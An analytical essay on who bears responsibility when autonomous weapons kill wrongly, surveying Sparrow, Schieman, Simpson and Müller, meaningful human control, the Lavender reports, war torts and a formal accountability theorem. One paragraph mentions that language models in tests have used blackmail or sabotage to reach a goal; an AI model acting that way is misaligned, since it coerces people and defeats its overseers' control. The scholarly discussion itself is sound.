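Nobody disputes what Oimann calls the easy cases. An engineer who programs an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is guilty, and so is an operator who uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. The dispute is about harm that no human caused intentionally or carelessly. Oimann sorts the positions by whether their defenders think responsibility gaps exist, are new and can be closed.

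She places Matthias, Sparrow, Heather Roff and Roos de Jong among those who think the gaps are real and cannot be closed. The legal scholar Marco Sassòli denies that there is a gap, because he thinks weapons differ in kind from human beings, no matter how sophisticated the weapons are. Patrick Taylor Smith accepts that the gaps exist but denies that they are new, since human soldiers also do things that their commanders neither ordered nor expected. Sebastian Köhler compares the machines to police dogs and racehorses. If a dog bites someone even though its handler took every precaution, he would call this an accident and not a moral problem.

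Others argue that responsibility can still be assigned. Sven Nyholm says that a military robot acts under human supervision, like a child who gardens while a parent watches, so the supervisors are responsible. Daniel Tigard would hold the machine itself responsible and restrict what it may do or rewrite its code.

Oimann finds that much of the disagreement depends on whether a writer compares autonomous weapons to other weapons or to soldiers. She thinks they are more than tools but not moral agents. She also warns against closing the responsibility gap too easily by pointing to the engineers. The makers of a rifle are responsible for its safety, but the soldier is still responsible for the shot. Likewise, blaming someone for a drone's design does not settle who is responsible for its use.

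### Blaming the people who use the tool

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman sides with those who treat the weapon as a tool, and argues that ordinary military ethics already explains who is to blame. Soldiers kill on behalf of a political community, and their commanders share responsibility for how they do it. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Green had said four times in a mental health screening that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had told his battalion commander the same. Schieman thinks Green's superiors were to blame too, because they left him in a combat role, and that they would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone.

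Green's case shows that one person's free choice does not cancel another's blame, which is a problem for Sparrow's argument. But Green's superiors had clear warnings, so the case doesn't settle who is to blame if a drone passes every reasonable test and then bombs surrendering soldiers.

Schieman's other example, Captor, is closer to an autonomous weapon. The US Navy introduced this undersea mine in the late 1970s. It listened for the sound of a Soviet submarine and then launched a torpedo at it. It could not determine whether the two countries were at war, or whether sinking the submarine was worth the risk to other ships, so officers had to consider those questions when they chose where and when to lay it. Users must put tighter restrictions on a weapon that can assess less on its own. For more sophisticated machines, Schieman recommends the caution that the law applies to teenagers, who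 may do some adult things but not others.

Sparrow objected that blaming the commander may be unfair. Schieman replies, "so much the worse for fairness", arguing that command has always been a heavy burden. This reply is too quick, because Sparrow asked whom we can *justly* hold responsible, and an army that punishes an innocent commander has not found such a person. Schieman argues more convincingly that a commander can be to blame for poor judgement about what a weapon can safely do, though this applies only if her judgement was poor.

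### Is control necessary for responsibility?

Lauwaert and Oimann reject Matthias and Sparrow's shared assumption that people are responsible only for what they can control. They describe a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver cannot control the car during the seizure but is still responsible, because he knew the risk and chose to drive.

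One proposal sets three conditions for moral responsibility: the person helped cause the harm, was able to weigh the options and decide, and knew (or should have known) what might happen. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon can meet all three. She knows that it might kill civilians, even though she cannot predict which ones.

The driver's seizure is a good counterexample to the claim that losing control always removes responsibility, but how much he is to blame depends on the details. If he had ignored his doctor's advice, he would deserve a lot of blame. If he had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had cleared him to drive, we might not blame him at all. Almost any attack in an inhabited area carries some foreseeable risk to civilians, so knowing about the risk is not enough to make a commander guilty of every accidental death.

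Lauwaert and Oimann partly allow for this. They hold that a responsible person is a candidate for punishment but may not deserve any. They also accept that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. They therefore reject the claim that autonomous weapons always create a gap, but not the claim that they sometimes do.

### Deaths that are nobody's crime

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think that nobody may be to blame for some deaths that seem wrongful, and that armies may still use autonomous weapons. They begin with Sparrow's comparison of these weapons with children. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller say that if the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. But when Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed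 them, Kony and his lieutenants were responsible for the killings that followed, because they had given weapons to people who were not competent to use them.

This seems right, and it undermines the step about the commander in Sparrow's argument. An adult's free choice can relieve others of blame because the adult can take the blame instead. A child or a machine can't, so it is hard to see why its choices should relieve the person who armed it. Sparrow could still reply that the commander is to blame only for using the machine, and that if she had good reason to trust it, she may have done nothing wrong.

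Simpson and Müller deal with such cases by treating weapons like other engineered products. If a 7-ton lorry breaks a bridge with a 5-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge collapses in a flood that engineers expect only once in 300 years, and strengthening it would have taken money from better uses, the deaths are tragic but nobody is at fault.

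For some products, a single failure doesn't show that the product is less safe than it should be. Simpson and Müller imagine an anti-malarial drug that should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If one patient hallucinates, the drug may still meet that standard. The company may owe the patient compensation even if it wasn't wrong to sell the drug.

They divide responsibility for weapons in the same way. Public authorities set the required reliability, engineers build the weapon to that standard, and commanders use it within its limits. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the resulting deaths. But the standard might permit a weapon that attacks, for example, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If everyone has done their job, nobody is to blame for those deaths.

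Whether such a standard is acceptable depends on the risk to civilians on the other side. Let *r*₁ be their risk of unjust death from an army made up only of humans, and *r*₂ their risk from an army that also uses autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller set two conditions:

- *r*₂ < *r*₁
- *r*₂ is as low as technology can feasibly make it.

They care about how the risk is distributed as well as the total number of deaths. To show why, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death:

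| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than policy E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were before, for the benefit of everyone else. Policy G is unequal too, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that good autonomous weapons would be like policy G. An army that used them would keep its own soldiers out of danger, and civilians on the other side would also be safer than if they faced human troops.

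A low average risk would not be enough to show this. A drone that is very accurate overall but tends to mistake rakes for rifles might make townspeople safer and farmers less safe, as in policy F. The authorities setting the standard would also belong to the attacking state, and the civilians at risk would have no say in it.

If the conditions hold for everyone, the reply shows that Sparrow's principle has an odd consequence. Suppose an army removed every careless engineer and reckless commander. Its weapons would kill fewer people wrongly, but nobody would be to blame for the wrongful deaths that remained. A principle that condemned weapons because they typically leave nobody to blame would count against this army but not against a careless one.

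Sparrow can avoid this result by separating responsibility from guilt. A commander who did nothing wrong can still accept responsibility for a death, tell the family what happened and explain why she used the weapon. This would meet much of what Sparrow thinks we owe our enemies, but it would also mean that the weapon need not leave a gap in responsibility.

Lauwaert and Oimann go further and suggest that a responsibility gap might do little harm. One purpose of blame is to prevent a wrong from happening again, and a programmer may be able to do that by correcting the software. Another is to affirm that the victim mattered, which they suggest a funeral can do. Correcting the software is a good answer where it is possible. A funeral is a weaker one because the victim's own community usually holds it, whereas Sparrow wants the people who did the killing to show respect. A public inquiry by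 the attacking state would come closer to that.

### Could we punish the machine?

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley objects that Simpson and Müller's approach works only for fairly simple machines. Suppose an army trains a battalion so well that it commits fewer crimes than any before it. If one of its soldiers murders a prisoner, we still blame him, whatever the battalion's overall record. Cogley thinks we would also blame a robot that could really make moral choices.

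Cogley therefore defends punishing such robots. A robot that worked well among people would have to learn from their criticism, so he imagines giving it "machine guilt", an internal state that registers that an action was wrong, and how seriously, and then changes how the robot evaluates similar actions. The robot would feel no pain, so sending it to war would not endanger another being that can suffer. But it could acknowledge that it had done wrong and act differently in future, and he thinks this would be enough for it to deserve blame.

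Cogley accepts that treatment that does no harm may not strictly count as punishment. He argues that disabling or destroying the robot could still express condemnation, deter other robots and teach the robot not to repeat the act. He sees no loss if the only thing missing is the satisfaction of hurting someone.

People might also be willing to blame a robot. Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly told participants that they had lost. 65% of them held the robot at least partly accountable, while none said they would hold a vending machine accountable. This suggests that Danaher's retribution gap may be smaller than he feared. But the experimenters were controlling Robovie, and most participants believed it was acting on its own. People's readiness to blame a robot is therefore poor evidence that it deserves blame, and an army could exploit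 that readiness to protect its officers.

Much of what Cogley describes also resembles repair. Engineers already retrain software after a failure without thinking of this as punishment. He concedes that engineers could design robots to correct themselves, without punishment, as soon as someone told them they had done wrong. If so, punishing a robot would mainly send a message to the victims, which the army could do more sincerely by explaining its own part in the killing.

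### Unpredictable machines that are not agents

Cogley says that his argument does not apply to current weapons or to those likely in the near future. Sparrow regards existing autonomous weapons as comparable to artillery and other long-range weapons that may go astray, and his argument applies fully only to machines that have something like beliefs and values and make their own decisions. Matthias requires much less of the machine. An elevator that learns from traffic in a building is enough to create the responsibility gap he describes. Writers who combine Sparrow's argument with Matthias's can make the problem look both more urgent and harder to solve than either argument shows.

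An autonomous weapon can be unpredictable without being an agent. A drone that mistakes a farmer for a soldier has not decided to murder him, so the people who sent it cannot shift the blame onto the drone. Oimann mentions a United Nations report that a Kargu-2 drone may have attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to its operator. If it did so unlawfully, investigators should start with what its users knew and what they set it to attack, and they would not need a theory of machine autonomy to do so.

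Unpredictability can still give people an excuse. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a soldier who orders a semi-autonomous drone to fire at a terrorism suspect, but a manufacturing defect has caused the drone to identify the wrong person. They expect most people to think the soldier less responsible than if he had shot the man with a pistol. Sparrow raises a similar question about a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe. In both cases a person makes the final decision, so the doubt about blame comes from the machine's unreliable information. The same doubt would arise even if nobody called the machine autonomous.

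How good the excuse is depends on what the person should have known, and this changes as people learn more about how machines fail. The first commander whose drone recognises vehicles by the ground around them may have a fair excuse. Once researchers have published experiments showing that networks do this, later commanders have a much weaker one. But someone in the army has to read the research and tell them, so the active responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe is important here.

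Language models make blame harder to assign, because they can give reasons for their choices and, in tests, have used blackmail or sabotage to reach a goal. If such a model directed an aircraft, it would resemble Sparrow's example much more closely than Captor does. But the people who chose to arm it would have had warning from those tests. Unless the model could take the blame itself, the argument about Kony would apply to the people who armed it.

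Part of Sparrow's problem would remain even then. The officers who armed the model would be guilty of taking an unreasonable risk with the lives of soldiers who might surrender, but none of them would have decided to bomb soldiers who were surrendering. A pilot who did that would be a murderer, while the most serious charge against the officers for the same deaths might be recklessness.

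## Can responsibility be secured in advance?

An army can arrange before a war that somebody will have to explain, pay compensation or resign if an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, but not that somebody will deserve punishment, because that depends on what people knew and did. Proposals for closing the responsibility gap are therefore more convincing when they aim at explanation and compensation rather than guilt.

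### Signing a blank cheque

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that we can blame neither the programmers nor an unfeeling machine for what a truly autonomous weapon does. But they think he overlooked that a president or general could volunteer, before an army used such weapons, to take the blame for whatever the weapons did. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility, because the volunteer accepts the blame without knowing what the weapons will do. In return, she gets the prestige of high office, and the credit if the weapons do well.

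Champagne and Tonkens take as their model a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct even if nobody can trace it to anything she did. Filler writes in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that the US Navy applies this idea, so a captain loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin at the time. Champagne and Tonkens think this arrangement also answers Sparrow's worry that blaming the commander is unfair, provided she agreed freely and knew what she was agreeing to. If nobody will agree, they say, the army should not use the weapons.

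The arrangement would give a powerful person a strong reason to ask hard questions about a weapon before using it. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the answers might even be enough to stop the development of such weapons.

Consent can't make a person guilty. No court will let a mother serve her son's prison sentence, however willing and well informed she is. Suppose a general accepts responsibility in writing for an autonomous weapon's actions, has it tested thoroughly and uses it only where the tests apply, but it still bombs soldiers who are surrendering. If she did nothing wrong, her signature doesn't make her guilty, and if she had been careless, she would be to blame even without it.

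Champagne and Tonkens anticipate an objection like this and answer that people can create responsibility by agreement, without any causal link to the act. That is true of debts. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend doesn't, even though she never spent the money. A blank cheque could similarly oblige a general to resign or to face the victims' families, but it is hard to see how it could make her deserve prison. The navy captain fits this pattern, since her penalty is losing her command.

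In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a similar arrangement called a "moral gambit". Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, explains that it covers designers and developers as well as the people who deploy a weapon. They go ahead knowing that the weapon may do something nobody predicted, and they accept moral responsibility if it does. They must first learn as much as they can about the weapon and weigh its risks against its benefits, and their institutions must provide audits and a way to put mistakes right. But Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for non-lethal uses, so it cannot justify a weapon meant to kill.

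Chomanski doubts that armies would keep their side of the bargain. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first called the strike necessary and later admitted it was a tragic mistake, but punished nobody. In the American military, commanders also decide whether a case goes to trial, and a commander may not want a court to examine her own judgement. If an army is this lenient about mistakes made by people, its officers may have little to fear from signing to accept responsibility for a machine's.

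If armies did enforce the bargain, officers might become too cautious. Chomanski compares them with officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who are blamed if they approve a harmful drug but seldom if patients die waiting for a good one. In the early 1980s, an FDA team was ready to approve the first genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Their supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An officer who must answer for every death a drone causes, but for none that it could have prevented, has the same reason to delay.

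### Designing for control

A blank cheque leaves the weapon as it is and finds someone to answer for it. Engineers and armies could instead try to design the weapon, and the organisation around it, so that people keep the kind of control that makes them responsible. Campaigners and diplomats call this meaningful human control, but they adopted the phrase before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions:

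- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: people can always trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

They adapted these from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions if, roughly, they would act differently when they had good reason to. Suppose a commander wants a drone to destroy enemy lorries without harming civilians, and a school bus pulls in among the lorries. The drone is tracking her reasons if it holds fire, even if she is asleep, but not if it attacks, even with her watching on a screen.

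Putting a person in the loop therefore does not ensure control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that the person may lack the information or the options to influence what happens, for instance if her whole job is to press a button when a light comes on. She may also misunderstand what the system can do. They warn that a law that holds her responsible anyway may be unfair to her and hard to enforce in court. The same warning applies to the general who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does.

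This is a better account of control than counting the people in the loop, but it doesn't make control easier to guarantee, because engineers can't prove that a weapon trained on data will always recognise a bus or a surrendering soldier. Tracking is also most likely to fail in situations that nobody foresaw, where it is hardest to say who is responsible.

Tracing is easier to arrange in advance. Miller argues that armies can close some responsibility gaps by redesigning jobs to give someone a duty that nobody had before. If an officer's job includes checking that a drone can recognise buses, she is answerable for failing to do it. Englert and colleagues would require every autonomous robot to have a legal custodian, registered with a national or international authority, who is responsible if the robot commits an offence. The robot would also keep a log signed with a secret cryptographic key,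 so that investigators could detect any later changes.

Such records are valuable, but Filler warns against confusing traceability with accountability. A log can help investigators reconstruct how a weapon came to attack a bus, but a person still has to answer for having used the weapon. The log may also lead investigators to someone who had very little control.

### Approving a target in twenty seconds

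The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system may be blamed for its failures despite having had little control over it. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the operator takes the blame, the system keeps its good reputation, and so do the people who designed it and decided how to use it.

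Israel's use of a program called Lavender in Gaza shows how little judgement an approval can involve. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, even though they knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army disputed the report, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

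If the officers' account is right, one of them could have approved 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them by mistake. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since a person approved each target, and a log would correctly identify that person. But whoever decided that 20 seconds was long enough and that a 10% error rate was acceptable had far more control over how many of the wrong people died. The officer who approves a target also doesn't set the policy on how much danger to nearby civilians is acceptable. Miller thinks the AI systems that Israel seems to be using in Gaza apply a very permissive version of proportionality, which can put tens of civilians in extreme danger for the sake of a single militant.

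Abraham's report describes approval without real judgement, but it does not show an approving officer taking the blame for a mistake, so it covers only half of what Elish had in mind. Filler explains how an officer could come to be blamed. As programs take over more of the decisions, people become "liability-bearing bottlenecks", and senior leaders can claim they lacked knowledge or control, which pushes the blame down to their subordinates.

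The person who presses the button may still deserve some of the blame. An officer who knows that one target in ten is a mistake, and that she can't spot the mistakes in 20 seconds, can object or refuse. But an army that wanted to hold the right people responsible would record who set the time limit and accepted the error rate, as well as who approved each strike.

### Who is liable for a bombed bus?

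Suppose a captain orders a sergeant to launch an autonomous drone against enemy lorries on a country road. The captain has read in a test report that the drone mistakes one bus in 20 for a lorry. She also knows that families are fleeing along the road by bus. She could easily send a reconnaissance drone to look first, but she doesn't. She hopes the drone won't hit a bus. The sergeant knows nothing about the report or the families. The drone destroys a bus and kills 30 people. The strike is unlawful because the captain failed to take a feasible precaution.

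To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors must usually prove something about the accused's state of mind. At the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a crime if the attack is intentional. The captain meant to attack lorries, so the court would probably acquit her. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a broader test in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. It held that recklessness could be enough. Roughly, someone is reckless if she knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason. The captain might well be guilty under this test. The sergeant would be innocent under either test. The drone can't be guilty because, as Miller argues, a crime requires intentions and a machine has none.

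Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes if she knew, or should have known, that they were committing them or were about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine therefore covers killings by an autonomous weapon only if someone under the officer's command committed a crime. The sergeant committed none and the drone can't commit one, so the doctrine does not apply to the captain. It might apply to her colonel if the captain's recklessness was a crime and the colonel ignored it.

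States are also responsible for what their armed forces do. The dead passengers' government would have to prove only that the attacking forces broke the rule on precautions, not that anyone intended to kill civilians. The attacking state would then owe reparation. A finding of state responsibility doesn't send anyone to prison, though. The families usually can't sue, because other countries' courts generally give a state immunity for what its forces do in war, so they depend on their own government to pursue the claim.

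In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons would cause serious violations of the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposed strengthening states' liability for these violations by treating them as "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, for which the usual remedy is money. In 2022 she went further and proposed that states pay for civilian harm even if the attack was lawful.

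If the drone in the captain's case had been well tested, the army had taken every feasible precaution and nobody could have known about the flaw, the strike would probably have been lawful, as an honest and reasonable mistake.

| Basis of liability | The captain knew about the flaw | Nobody could have known |
|---|---|---|
| War crime requiring intent | Probably nobody | Nobody |
| War crime requiring only recklessness | Probably the captain | Nobody |
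| Command responsibility | Perhaps the colonel | Nobody |
| State responsibility | The state | Probably nobody |
| War torts, as proposed in 2016 | The state | Probably nobody |
| War torts, as proposed in 2022 | The state | The state |

Only Crootof's later proposal would compensate the families in both cases, and their loss is equally great in each. It would also give armies a financial reason to buy safer weapons. But a rich state might treat the payments as a normal cost of war, and money alone would not meet Sparrow's demand that someone take responsibility for each death. The states that would have to pay would also have to agree to the proposal.

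### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that better laws of this kind cannot solve the whole problem. They use a mathematical model of people and machines working together, in which each member of the group receives a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. They propose four axioms for a legitimate division:

1. Attributability: a member has a share only if its actions affected the probability of the outcome.
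2. Foreseeability bound: no member's share is greater than the probability of the outcome, given that member's action and what it knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some minimum size.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem applies only if the group contains a feedback loop with at least one person and one machine. For example, a program may suggest targets to a commander, who instructs a drone, which sends video back to the program. The number of members in the smallest such loop, written |C_min|, is 3 in this example.

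They measure each machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that it acts in a way its supervisor would not approve. The other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If these are 0.875 and 0.8, its autonomy is 0.7. Let *a* be the autonomy of the least autonomous machine in any such loop. The proof then has four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the smallest loop. By attributability, nobody else can have a share of the responsibility for them.
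2. Each member of the loop depends on machines whose choices it can only partly predict. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that none of them can therefore foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*.
3. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share can exceed 1 − *a*, so all the shares together cannot exceed |C_min| × (1 − *a*).
4. By completeness, the shares must add up to 1. This is impossible if |C_min| × (1 − *a*) is less than 1, which is the case whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|.

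For the loop of three, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each member can take at most 30% of the responsibility. Together they can take 90%, and the other 10% belongs to nobody. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random groups, each with five people and five machines. Some responsibility was left over in every group with a mixed loop and autonomy above the threshold, and none in any group below it. A working program had to produce this result, because it calculated the leftover responsibility with the theorem's own formula. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the simulations test only the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real organisations.

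The theorem's feedback condition excludes the kind of weapon that worries critics most. If a commander launches a drone and never hears from it again, the two don't form a loop, so the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the drone is. Larger loops also make responsibility easier to assign. Four members with an autonomy of 0.7 each could take up to 120% of the responsibility between them, so an army could close the gap on paper by adding a clerk to pass on messages.

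Machines can also have shares of responsibility in this model. If *a* is 0.6, each of the loop's three members can take up to 40%, so they can divide all of it. But the commander is the only person in the loop, so at least 60% must go to the program and the drone. If Sparrow is right that machines can't be responsible, most of the responsibility has gone to members that can't bear it, even though the group is below the threshold.

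### Which axiom should we give up?

The foreseeability bound is the least plausible of the four axioms. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. If the stranger dies, almost everyone would hold the man fully responsible. But he knew only that he had a one-in-six chance of killing the stranger, so the axiom limits his share of the responsibility to one sixth, and nobody is responsible for the rest.

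This case involves no machine or feedback loop, so the axioms can conflict over ordinary human wrongs too. Tibebu and Shemtaga offer a proof that all responsibility can be divided when autonomy is below the threshold, but it assumes that the probabilities with which the members could foresee the outcome add up to at least 1. That assumption is false for the man with the revolver.

The axiom treats the probability of a harm as a share of the responsibility for it. A low probability can make someone less blameworthy. If the chance of killing the stranger had been one in a billion, we might not blame the man at all. But then there would be less blame in total, and we would have no reason to assign the rest to someone else.

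The step about foresight in a loop is also doubtful, because unpredictable choices do not always make the type of outcome unpredictable. A commander who sends a highly unpredictable drone to attack people in a crowded market can't foresee whom it will kill, but she can be almost certain that it will kill someone.

Giving up another axiom is less attractive or achieves less. Relaxing completeness to let 10% of the responsibility go unassigned would raise the threshold for a loop of three only from 0.67 to 0.7. Abandoning non-vacuity would not help, since the proof doesn't use it. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as in traditions such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics that treat responsibility as collective. But that rule would let an army blame a private who had nothing to do with the killing.

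Under the existing doctrine of joint and several liability, a court can hold each of several defendants liable for all of an indivisible harm they caused. If the drone's manufacturer and the defence ministry were both liable in this way for the bombed bus, the families could recover the full amount from either, though not twice. Nobody would first have to work out shares that added up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga see this doctrine as a precedent for the shared accountability they recommend above the threshold. It suits compensation, but in a criminal court prosecutors must still prove each defendant's own guilt.

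Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, offer a way to keep individual responsibility in some of these cases by asking who could have made sure that somebody would be responsible. A reviewer who fails to review a conference paper is responsible for that failure. If nobody assigned a reviewer, no reviewer is responsible, but the committee chair is responsible for that gap. They prove that such gaps always close at some level when a fixed number of agents choose in turn, each acting once and knowing the earlier choices.

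The theorem allows agents to be machines, so it does not ensure that the responsible one is a person. It also does not cover loops in which members act repeatedly. But the idea applies well to armies. If a general sends drones to war without assigning anyone to read the test reports, there may be nobody to blame for ignoring a warning about buses, and the general is to blame for leaving that gap.

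### "Provably unavoidable"

Impossibility proofs may also give the guilty an excuse. Englert and colleagues warn that a government whose weapon violated the laws of war could call the violation "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception" and cite the halting problem. It might similarly use Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem to argue that full accountability was mathematically impossible.

The excuse misuses Turing's theorem, which does not show that any particular killing was unavoidable. The drone bombed the bus because it misread an image. Even when a weapon's makers can't eliminate some kind of error, the army can usually avoid the resulting deaths by not using the weapon.

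Knowing about a risk often makes a person more blameworthy. Miller argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Harm that would otherwise be an accident can also count as reckless if the person knew of the risk. A defence minister who tells a court that experts had proved errors were inevitable is admitting that she knew they would happen.

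How much this admission matters depends on exactly what the captain knew. A report that the drone mistakes one bus in 20 for a lorry helps her estimate the danger on a particular road and decide what to check before launching, which an impossibility proof does not. Her knowledge is therefore much stronger evidence of guilt than a minister's general awareness that no software is perfect.

The signature that Champagne and Tonkens want could have a more modest use. An army could require the officer who approves a weapon for a mission to sign a statement listing the test results she has read and the risks she has accepted. Signing would not make her guilty of everything the weapon did, but if it bombed a bus, she could not claim that nobody had warned her.

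## Is it fair to demand a guarantee that human soldiers cannot give?

An officer who sends human soldiers into a town also risks other people's lives, and nobody asks her to guarantee that no soldier will kill wrongly. Demanding a guarantee only from machines would be unfair if machines and soldiers failed in the same way, but they fail differently. Identical machines might all fail at once, so killing fewer innocent people on average is not enough to show that they are the better choice.

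### The case for comparing machines with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, is the best-known defender of this comparison. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) summarises his argument that future machines may follow the rules of war better than soldiers do. They could have better sensors and combine information from many sources more quickly. They could take greater risks to identify a target, for example by flying close to a lorry that a frightened soldier would shoot at from a distance. They would also be free of fear and anger, and perhaps of human biases.

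Arkin hopes to prevent killings like those at Haditha in Iraq. On 19 November 2005, a roadside bomb there killed an American Marine and injured several others, and Marines from the same company then killed Iraqi civilians. A drone would not have wanted revenge for the dead Marine. PBS's *Newly Discovered Documents Recount Killing of Iraqi Citizens in Haditha* reports that the general in charge of American forces in the province testified that civilian deaths were "a cost of doing business".

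Armies train, supervise and arm soldiers, but nobody has ever verified a soldier's ethics. No one can read a recruit's brain or prove how he will behave after a friend dies. If an army is going to fight in a town either way, and machines would kill fewer innocent people there than soldiers would, anyone who still prefers to send soldiers has to explain what justifies the extra deaths.

### What American troops in Iraq reported

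Arkin supports his case with evidence about American troops in Iraq. In 2006, a team working for the US Army's Surgeon General surveyed soldiers and Marines there about their mental health and, for the first time, about battlefield ethics. The results appeared in *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The advocacy group Human Rights First listed how many agreed with some of the statements:

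| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it will save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a non-combatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

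The claim in *Warfare* about how many troops would not report such a comrade comes from the answers about reporting. It goes too far, because the survey also allowed neutral answers, so the claim probably counts some undecided troops as unwilling to report. The figures also vary between accounts. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts the share of soldiers who would report the comrade at 44%.

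Some troops also admitted to misconduct. Warner and colleagues report that 13% of the 1,320 soldiers in the survey had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed private property, and 6% had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant. Another 11% said that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish a mission. A survey of 2,195 soldiers the next year produced similar results.

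These figures are bad, but they don't describe the whole army. The Associated Press reported that officials had picked units that had seen the most combat. More importantly, the survey covered insults, property and attitudes, but didn't measure how often soldiers kill wrongly. Arkin needs that rate to show that a drone would do better than soldiers. Even an anonymous survey that asked about wrongful killing might undercount it, because soldiers who admit to breaking a door may not admit to murder.

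Soldiers' conduct can also improve. General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, responded to the survey with a letter reminding his troops of their values, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. One division also developed a 60-to-90-minute training session in which officers showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and discussed them with their own soldiers. Warner and colleagues surveyed one brigade before and after the training. The share of soldiers who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

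The training may not explain all of the improvement, since the study had no comparison group of soldiers who missed it, and the brigade's circumstances could have changed in the months between the surveys. But if even part of the improvement came from a 90-minute discussion, comparing a carefully designed machine with badly prepared soldiers would be misleading, because an army with the money to develop an ethical drone can also afford to train its troops.

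But training can't guarantee moral conduct. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, acknowledged that no training can cover every scenario, offer "comprehensive assurances" or prevent every violation.

### Should we expect perfection?

Sparrow agrees with Arkin that soldiers often behave badly, but he thinks Arkin sets the wrong standard. Suppose a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants. The soldier could not defend this by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow argues that the right standard is perfection when innocent lives are at stake. We can reasonably expect soldiers to meet it, even though they seldom do, because they could always choose not to attack civilians. He thinks that using a machine we can't expect to meet this standard is defensible only if the number of civilian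 deaths is all that matters.

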